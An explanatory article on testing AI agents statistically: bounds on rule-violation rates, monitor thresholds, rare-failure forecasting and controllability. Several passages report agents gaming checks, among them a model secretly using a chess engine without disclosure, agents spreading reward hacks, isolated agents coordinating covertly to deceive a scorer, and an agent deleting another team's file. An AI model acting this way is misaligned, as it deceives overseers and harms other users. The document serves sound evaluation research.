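| Repeating a successful invoice every day for a year | Never fails | 97% chance of at least one failure |

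The retry row assumes that something detects the failure and that the agent can safely try again, which is not true of a payment that has already left the account. In general, the share of tasks that fail twice in a row is

$$\mathbb{E}[q(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}[q(X)]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(q(X))$$

Suppose a deterministic agent always fails the same 1% of tasks, while a stochastic agent has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any task. The chance that both the first attempt and a retry fail is 1% for the deterministic agent and 0.01% for the stochastic one. Real agents usually lie in between. In METR's repeated runs, an agent always failed some tasks and had mixed results on others. If half of an agent's failures come from tasks it always fails, a retry removes only about half of them.

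A deterministic agent is easier to repair because it fails on the same invoice every time, so one replay after a repair shows whether that invoice now works. The stochastic agent would pass a single replay 99% of the time even if the repair had done nothing, so an engineer would need 299 replays to have a 95% chance of catching a repair that didn't work. Even if determinism made each run ten times slower, one deterministic replay would take about a thirtieth as long as those 299 replays.

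Repeatable errors also help an attacker. Someone who finds an invoice that makes the deterministic agent overpay can resend it and succeed every time until the operator blocks it. Against the stochastic agent, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, but 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Randomness therefore gives little protection unless the operator limits the number of attempts.

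### When determinism is worth the price

Determinism is most clearly useful for debugging and regression tests, because engineers replay the same cases many times and usually don't need fast answers. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for these purposes. Determinism also helps in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Small numerical differences between the program that generates the outputs and the program that trains on them can ruin a training run. Thinking Machines Lab saw the reward collapse partway through one such run, and prevented this by making the two programs' results bit-identical.

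An audit does not always require determinism. An operator who only needs to know what an agent did can log its outputs and tool calls. If the model is deterministic, an auditor with the same model and setup can also check the log by rerunning the recorded inputs and comparing the results. Determinism also lets an investigator change one instruction and attribute any difference in the model's output to that change.

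Determinism doesn't limit what the agent will do with an input that nobody has tried. Qin and colleagues point out that their definition of determinism doesn't require correct output. It also doesn't require similar outputs for similar inputs. Adding a date to the prompt creates a new input, and the agent may succeed with one version and fail with the other. Greedy decoding also doesn't seem to make a model easier to steer. In experiments covered in a later section, models were about equally controllable with greedy decoding and with sampling.

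There is an exception when the operator can test every possible input. If an agent receives its tasks only from a form with three menus of 20 options each, there are 8,000 possible tasks. If the model is deterministic and its tools always return the same results, the operator can test each task once, and the results will hold for every later run while the setup stays the same. A stochastic agent could pass all 8,000 tests and still fail on any of the tasks in a later run.

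An agent that reads emails or web pages has far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, so determinism alone cannot provide the assurance people want from it in safety-critical systems. The operator has to estimate the failure rate from a sample of tasks. If an agent completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without failing, that is no better evidence about the next new task when the agent is deterministic than when it is stochastic.

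## Measuring how often an agent breaks a rule

Suppose the operator of the office-supplies agent has stated the limit and now wants to know how often the agent exceeds it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the tasks the agent will face, and draw test tasks from them at random.
2. Fix the model version, instructions, tools and sampling settings.
3. Decide how many runs to do.
4. Do the runs and count those with at least one violation.
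5. Convert the count into an upper limit on the violation rate, with a confidence level.

A small change in the wording of the instructions can move the rate from one extreme to the other. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would test "your ability". In all 20 runs, Astra used a chess engine it found on the computer and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself. In the next five runs, Astra never used the engine and lost every game. Five runs are few, but the difference is too large to be luck. At 95% confidence, the rate was above 86% with the original wording and below 45% with the definition. Hoang also argues that the original wording left unclear whether using the engine was cheating.

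Someone also has to detect the violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything the agent did during a run, not only the final result. An agent that opened a forbidden customer file and then wrote a correct invoice would pass a check of the invoice alone. People can't read the records of thousands of runs, so the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model as a monitor to look for cheating for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute compared the monitor's results with cases that people had identified by hand, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some. If a monitor catches only 80% of violations, the operator should divide the upper limit on the violation rate by 0.8.

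### From a count to an upper limit

If each run has a probability $p$ of containing a violation, independently of the others, then $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes 300 runs without breaking the rule, the operator can report a violation rate of at most about 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. At ten minutes per run, one agent would need about 208 days to complete them, though many copies could run in parallel.

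If some runs contain violations, the upper limit is the rate at which a count that low or lower would have had a 5% chance. The operator then needs more runs to support the same limit:

| Runs with a violation | Runs needed for a limit of 1% | Runs needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | 628 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | 773 | About 78,000 |

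The 95% confidence level applies to the procedure, not to any one agent. If many operators tested their agents this way, at most 5% of them would get an upper limit below their agent's true rate. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes only moderately more runs, 459 clean ones instead of 299.

An agent whose true violation rate is below the permitted limit can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, 299 runs have a 78% chance of including at least one violation. To have a 90% chance of 299 clean runs, the agent needs a true rate of about 1 in 2,800. An operator who expects a rate close to the limit should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few violations.

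### What counts as one observation

These formulas assume independent observations, but the steps of a run are usually far from independent. Suppose an agent completes 20 runs of 50 steps each without a violation. Treating the 1,000 steps as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.3% per step. But if the agent either understands the spending rule at the first step and follows it throughout, or misunderstands it and breaks it throughout, the test contains only 20 independent observations and the upper limit is 14%.

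Most agents probably lie somewhere between these cases. If any two steps of the same run have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ runs of $m$ steps are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,000 steps are worth about 170. Operators rarely know $\rho$, so it is safer to count whole runs.

Runs can also be too similar. An operator might reach 300 runs by repeating 10 tasks 30 times each. If the agent always breaks the rule on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, there is a 60% chance that all 10 tasks are among the safe ones. The operator would then see 300 clean runs and report an upper limit of 1%, when the true rate is 5%. With 300 different tasks, the chance of seeing no violation would be about 1 in 5 million.

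With $q(x)$ again standing for the chance of failing on task $x$, the variance of the measured rate for $T$ tasks and $K$ runs of each is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q(X))}{T} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(X)(1-q(X))]}{TK}$$

Repeating each task more times reduces only the variance that comes from randomness within a task. If the operator has a fixed number of runs and wants to estimate the average violation rate, it is best to run many tasks once each. Repeats help show whether the failures always come from the same tasks.

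Dependence is stronger when agents share information. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could cheat to pass an automated check, and saw a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that the check had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Tests of single agents would badly underestimate the rate in such a network. An operator who plans to deploy such a network should test whole networks and count each as a single observation, although 300 observations would then require 76,800 agents.

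Agents that are supposed to work separately may still communicate. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating bounds from dependent records as an open problem.

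### Checking results as they arrive

An upper limit of the kind above is valid only if the operator fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose an agent's true violation rate is 1%, and its operator starts a new test of 299 runs whenever a violation occurs. Each test has a 5% chance of having no violations, so the chance that at least one of the first 20 tests has none is 64%. Stopping a test early because the results look good causes the same kind of error.

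Anytime-valid tests remove this problem by treating the evidence as winnings in a fair bet. The operator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that the violation rate is at least 1%. One suitable bet multiplies the money by $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.009$ after each clean run and by $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$ after each violation. If the rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is

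$$0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$$

and if the rate is higher, the expected multiplier is below 1. The operator therefore can't expect to make money if the hypothesis is true. By a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. So the operator can look after every run, stop as soon as the money reaches 20, and reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value.

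This freedom requires some extra runs. The bet above reaches 20 after 332 clean runs, compared with 299 for a test of fixed size. A single violation raises the total to 587, compared with 473 for a test designed to allow one. But an operator who sees a violation on run 298 can continue the test.

The operator can also find an upper limit on the rate of violations by making a similar bet against every possible rate and discarding each rate whose bet has ever reached 20 units. The highest remaining rate is the upper limit. The limits calculated after each run form a confidence sequence, which means that, with 95% probability, none of them ever falls below the true rate. If each bet favours a rate one tenth as high as the rate it tests, the limit falls to 1% after 332 runs without a violation and to about 0.33% after 1,000.

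An operator can also bet in the opposite direction to detect that a deployed agent has become worse. To test the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1%, the operator could multiply the money by five after each violation and reduce it by about 4% after each clean run. Two violations in the first seven runs would take the money above 20 times its starting amount and trigger an alarm. An agent that stays within the 1% limit has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, however long it runs.

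These bets require the hypothesis to hold for each new run, given everything that happened before, but the runs don't have to be independent. After a model update, earlier winnings are evidence only about the old model, so an operator who wants a limit for the new one should start again with 1 unit.

### Setting a warning threshold from past runs

Sometimes an operator wants to keep missed violations rare, even if the agent breaks the rule fairly often. Suppose a monitor gives every run a suspicion score, and a person reviews the run before it takes effect if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but gives the reviewer more work. Conformal risk control sets the threshold using calibration runs, which are past runs whose violations the operator knows.

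Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration run $i$ with threshold $\lambda$. Here the loss is 1 if the run contains a violation and its score is below the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can never increase the loss. If the loss can't exceed $B$ and the target is an average loss of at most $\alpha$, the operator picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha$$

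With 999 runs, a target of 1% and a maximum loss of 1, the losses can sum to at most 9. If 40 of the calibration runs contain violations, the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score among those 40. The monitor would then have missed the nine violations with lower scores and caught the other 31.

The extra $B$ accounts for the next run, whose result is not yet known. If the monitor misses violations in at most nine of the 999 runs, adding the next run brings the total to at most ten in 1,000, whatever its result. If the next run is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that the monitor misses a violation in it is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

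That argument depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 1,000 runs is equally probable. Independent runs of the same agent on tasks from the same source are exchangeable, but runs from before and after a model update are not, and neither are an attacker's attempts if each one builds on the last. The steps of a single run also have a natural order, so the operator should give each run one score, such as the highest score of any step.

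The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected and over future runs. With 999 runs, about 46% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true miss rate is above 1%, and about 7% give one whose miss rate is above 1.5%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold meets the target should allow only four misses instead of nine.

The guarantee is also an average over tasks. If refunds make up a tenth of the work, the monitor could miss violations in 9% of refund runs and 0.1% of other runs and still meet the target. An operator who cares about refunds in particular needs a separate calibration set for them. The method doesn't limit false alarms either, so a poor monitor may meet the target only by sending nearly every run to a person.

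### Forecasting violations too rare to sample

A company that handles a million requests a day may care about failures too rare to expect in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from smaller samples. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A thousand requests that all receive safe answers may still have different elicitation probabilities, and the pattern among the highest ones indicates what a larger sample would contain.

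They convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, the share of requests with a score above $\psi$ follows a simple rule when $\psi$ is large:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast highest probability is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, for 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for 100,000.

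Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce a specific harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

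Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It was also better at forecasting the chance of at least one harmful answer when each request gets one reply. From samples of 1,000, its average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. The chance of at least one harmful answer was sometimes high even when no single request was especially risky.

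Calculating the probability of one exact answer takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked each answer for a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast how often models with different instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, again with small errors. Neither test involved an agent taking real actions.

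These forecasts have no confidence level, and they depend heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest. They also assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues checked the method only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, because generating billions of requests would cost too much. The method is good for finding out that a model is probably too risky to release, but a low forecast should not replace an upper limit.

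Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If each answer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer takes 1,000 attempts on average. It often arrives much sooner, and a lower bound that holds at least 90% of the time can be no higher than 106 attempts. Davidov and colleagues aim to predict such a bound for every new prompt without sampling thousands of answers to it.

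They first train a model to predict the bound from the prompt's text. The model may be wrong, so they correct its predictions using separate calibration prompts. Sampling every prompt until it produces an unsafe answer would take too long, so they decide beforehand how many answers to sample for each one. Some prompts get enough to check the predicted bound, and others get none. They weight each sampled prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a prompt with a 1 in 4 chance counts four times. Finally, they choose the largest bounds for which they estimate that at most 10% of prompts produce an unsafe answer before their bound.

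Davidov and colleagues tested the method on about 99,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier labelled each as toxic or not. The bounds held for close to the intended 90% of new prompts with every sampling budget they tried. Without calibration, the predicted bounds were too cautious. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

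Their formal guarantee is weaker than this result. It subtracts an allowance for chance from the 90%:

$$P(T \ge \hat L) \ge 0.90 - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

$T$ is the number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one, $\hat L$ is the predicted bound, $n$ is the number of calibration prompts, $\gamma$ is the largest weight of any prompt, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With about 20,000 calibration prompts, 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) and $\gamma = 1$, its smallest possible value, the guaranteed share is about 87%. With $\gamma = 10$, it would be about 72%.

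The guarantee holds even if the answers to one prompt depend on one another, which is useful when a user keeps rephrasing a request. But the prompts must be independent draws from the same source, and the 90% is again an average. Davidov and colleagues warn that an operator can't pick the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds will hold. They also treated the toxicity classifier's labels as correct, so any violation the classifier misses makes the bounds too high.

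### How current agents score

The most detailed set of measurements for agents is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a team at Princeton University. It splits its four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
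| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes such as a new date format |
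| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy after a rewording of the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close the stated confidence is to the actual outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a violation |
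| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. With so few runs, the metric slightly overstates consistency, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

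The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each task five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

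Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most agents still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the team reworded the instructions.

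Safety improved more, with the newest models showing markedly lower violation rates on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But 26 tasks, each run five times, are too few to show that an agent's violation rate is very low. Even if an agent had no violations in all 130 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate would be 2.3% if the runs were independent, and 10.9% if all five runs of a task always had the same result. The measured rates also include errors made by the language model that judged the violations.

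More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that the company repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rate for each model is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

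| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of at least one case in 100 independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Practically 100% |

Even the best model is more likely than not to cheat at least once in 100 such runs. The rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% rate as Claude Fable 5.2, but Faisal gives it a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs could be as low as 70%.

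An operator's tasks may also differ from Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating happened in one scenario, its rate there would be 20%. An operator with similar tasks would see about 20 cases in 100 runs, while an operator whose tasks resembled the other 24 scenarios might see none.

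## Testing whether a model can be steered to the behaviour wanted

Suppose the purchasing agent should ask for approval before it orders from a new supplier, but measurements show that it often doesn't. Its operator will probably start by rewriting the instructions, and could also build a controller that sends a reminder after each lapse. Either approach can work only if some allowed input makes the agent ask. If none does, tuning the controller just means choosing among inputs that all fail, and the operator needs another kind of input, another model, or a block outside the model. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) therefore treat whether an outcome is attainable as a more basic question than how to intervene.

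### Reachable and controllable

Let $x_0$ be the starting state, such as an employee's request, $\mathcal{U}$ the set of allowed inputs, and $y_t$ the measured output after $t$ turns. The reachable set contains every output that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)=\{\,y : y_t=y \text{ for some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal{U}\,\}$$

A system is controllable on a set of outputs if it can be steered to every one of them from every starting state. Suppose some instruction makes an agent ask for approval when an employee orders paper, but no instruction makes it ask when the order is marked urgent. The system is then not controllable on any set of outputs that includes asking for approval.

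Whether a model can be steered to a given output depends on which inputs are allowed. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a transformer, the usual design of a language model, can almost always produce any output if someone can freely set the numbers that represent its input tokens. They used this result to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. Ordinary users can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the proof does not directly apply to their prompts.

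Text prompts have firmer limits. The three-menu form described earlier allows only 8,000 different requests, so it can't tell a deterministic agent which of 10,000 different tasks to do. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. If a family of tasks needs more information than the prompt can carry, some errors will remain however much data or training the model gets.

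Finding out whether a suitable prompt exists is also hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that this problem is NP-complete, even for greedy decoding and a single question with one required answer. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but no known method can quickly determine in every case whether a suitable one exists. Researchers therefore estimate reachable sets by searching or sampling.

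### Early results with short prompts

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model almost certain to produce it. They conclude that, under idealised assumptions, a well-trained chatbot is controllable. A sentence is meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet, and a well-trained model produces little else. They also postulate that input meanings and output meanings correspond almost one to one. They prove that a model is controllable only if its map from context to output covers every output, and that it is controllable if that map is also one to one. The one-to-one postulate assumes much of what an operator would want to check, so the result gives little information about any particular model.

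Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, objected to leaving out meaningless text, and tested real models with any prompt of up to 10 tokens. They placed the prompt before a passage from Wikipedia and searched for one that would make a chosen token the model's next word under greedy decoding. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of passages and targets if prompts of at most $k$ tokens fail to reach the target in at most a share $\epsilon$ of cases:

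$$P\big(y \notin \mathcal{R}^k(x_0)\big) \le \epsilon$$

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The word that really came next | At least 97% for all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | At least 85% for all three models |
| Any token, from most to least likely | 46% for Falcon-7b |

The true shares may be higher, because the search can miss a prompt that works. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so an output's low probability under ordinary prompts doesn't mean that no prompt can produce it.

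Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single self-attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a sum of contributions from the prompt and from the fixed passage. To get a desired output exactly, the prompt has to cancel whatever part of the passage's contribution points in another direction. A prompt of $k$ tokens can cancel at most $k\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the prompt's token representations. So the output is unreachable if

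$$\lVert Y_{x,\perp}\rVert > k\gamma$$

where $Y_{x,\perp}$ is the part to cancel, calculated from the passage alone. If its length is 12 and $\gamma$ is 1.5, no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can work. A prompt of eight might. The limit grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so it rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. It doesn't cover a whole model, which has many such layers.

### Estimating what a model can reach

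In January 2026, researchers from Apple and two universities released GenCtrl, a toolkit that tests controllability by sampling. In the accompanying paper, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat the model as a closed box, so the method needs no access to its internals. It has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of the output with a lowest and a highest value, such as a formality score from 0 to 1.
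2. Divide the range into $N$ bins. A yes-or-no measure has two.
3. Pick a starting state at random. Run the model from it $m$ times, each time with inputs drawn at random from the allowed ones.
4. List the bins that received at least one output. These form the estimated reachable set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $k$ starting states, and keep only the bins that appear on every list.

As with the upper limits in the previous section, if each run has a probability of at least $p$ of landing in a bin, all $m$ runs miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. By the union bound, the chance of missing any of $N$ such bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the operator needs

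$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

For two bins, $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that comes to 368 runs per starting state. If the purchasing agent never asks for approval in 368 runs from one starting state, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that randomly drawn instructions make it ask less than 1% of the time from that state.

Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma3-4B, a small open model, by repeating the procedure 200 times. The formula gave 104 runs, though about 40 would have been enough. The paper's toxicity example gives 2,204 samples where the formula gives 5,073, so operators should do the calculation themselves rather than copy the example.

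Strict controllability is fragile, because one odd starting state can rule out an output. Cheng and colleagues therefore look for the outputs that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting states can reach, and call them the $\alpha$-controllable set. The number of starting states they require is

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted error from bins that the method wrongly keeps, and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding it. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=\delta_C=0.05$, the operator needs 57 starting states. A bin that fewer than 90% of starting states can reach has less than a 0.25% chance of appearing on all 57 lists. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the error exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most this figure divided by $\epsilon$, which is just under 5%.

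The guarantee also requires all 57 lists to be complete. If each list has a chance $\delta_R$ of missing something, the overall confidence is at least

$$(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$$

With 95% confidence in each list, this is $0.95^{58}$, or about 5%, so the 20,976 runs would guarantee almost nothing. The toolkit avoids this by starting from the overall confidence and searching for the combination of $\delta_C$ and $\delta_R$ that needs the fewest runs. In this example, 62 starting states with 861 runs each would give 95% overall confidence, for a total of about 53,000 runs.

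The method can also drop bins that it should keep. A bin that 95% of starting states can reach meets the 90% standard, but it has only about a 5% chance of appearing on all 57 lists. Cheng and colleagues' own example contains such false negatives, although they write that there are none. They count sentence lengths of two, three, five and eight words as controllable at $\alpha=0.25$, each reachable from three of four opening messages. An operator who tested all four openings and kept only the lengths on every list would drop all four lengths. A model may therefore be found uncontrollable only because a few starting states failed.

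### Asking for a formal story

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models for a story with a formality between 0% and 100%. A neural network scored each story, and an automatic reply told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. The conversation lasted up to five turns. The opening request contained either no examples or five short texts with their scores. Another model wrote the conversation openings used as starting states. All the tests used $p=0.05$, so they could miss outputs that occur in up to 5% of runs.

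Without examples, none of the models could cover the full range within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered all of it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For Qwen and Gemma, one turn with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without them, while for SmolLM3 the feedback helped more.

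Success on one task did not predict success on another. These are the shares of each range that the models covered with five examples and five turns:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Part | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Part | 100% | Part |

A model with full coverage can produce every output, but it may not produce the one requested. Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 on the formality scale. Feedback often made the models overshoot the target instead of settling on it, and sometimes it barely changed the score. When Qwen was asked for 96.31% formality, its first four answers all scored above 99.6%, and its fifth was identical to its second. In a test of image generators, two models covered every level of colour saturation, but the levels they produced had almost no correlation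 with the levels requested. An operator of such a model would know that a suitable input exists but not which one to use.

Without examples, coverage increased with size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Accuracy also improved, but most of the gain was reached by 4 billion parameters. Even the largest model had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for random scores. The experiments didn't include frontier models, which are far larger and may do much better.

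Each of these tests measured one property at a time. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures several at once, such as reading level and length, and reports that changing one often changes others the user didn't ask to change. Training with reinforcement learning made models more accurate, but the side effects remained. Joint tests need many more runs because three properties with 10 bins each can produce 1,000 combinations. If all were equally likely, $p$ could be no higher than 0.001, and each starting state would need about 9,900 runs.

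### Greedy and sampled decoding

The results above come from greedy decoding. Cheng and colleagues repeated the tests with five examples using sampling, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, and found the same broad pattern of successes and failures. However, sampling made the outputs more varied and less faithful to the requests, most visibly in the test with even and odd numbers.

With greedy decoding on a fully deterministic server, an input that reaches a bin once will reach it again from the same starting state. With sampling, one success shows only that an output in that bin is possible. If an instruction makes the purchasing agent ask for approval 2% of the time, 368 runs with that instruction would almost certainly include at least one success, and the method would count asking as reachable. The operator still has to measure how often the chosen instruction works.

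### Why an unreached output may still be dangerous

Sampling can help an operator find an input that produces a wanted behaviour, but it gives much weaker evidence that no allowed input produces a forbidden one. If an agent makes a forbidden payment in 1 run in 1,000, there is a 69% chance that 368 runs will include no such payment. Lowering $p$ to 1 in 10,000 would require about 37,000 runs per starting state, which could still miss rarer violations.

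The probability $p$ also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible four-token prompts. If only one of them triggers the payment, random sampling will practically never find it, but an attacker with a search method like the one Bhargava and colleagues used might. A test with ordinary instructions therefore can't show that an agent will withstand hostile ones.

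The formulas work for any distribution of prompts the tester chooses, but each result applies only to that distribution, the chosen measure and the tested kind of starting state. If the operator of the purchasing agent tests it on routine orders and staff then start forwarding suppliers' emails to it, the operator has to run the test again because the old result doesn't cover the new starting states. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that certificates of this kind hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". That conflicts with the limitations listed in the GenCtrl paper, which Amo Alonso co-wrote, and I think the GenCtrl paper is right.

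## Correcting behaviour by feedback

Even when tests show that an instruction makes the purchasing agent request approval, the agent can still omit the request in some runs. A feedback controller measures these omissions while the agent works and adjusts the agent's input to correct them. Any operator can make corrections between steps by checking what the agent did and sending it a message. An engineer with access to the model's internals can also make them while the model computes each token.

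### Steering vectors

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer receives a list of up to several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes a changed list to the next layer. Properties of the text, such as its language or how hostile it is, often correspond to directions in the space of possible activations.

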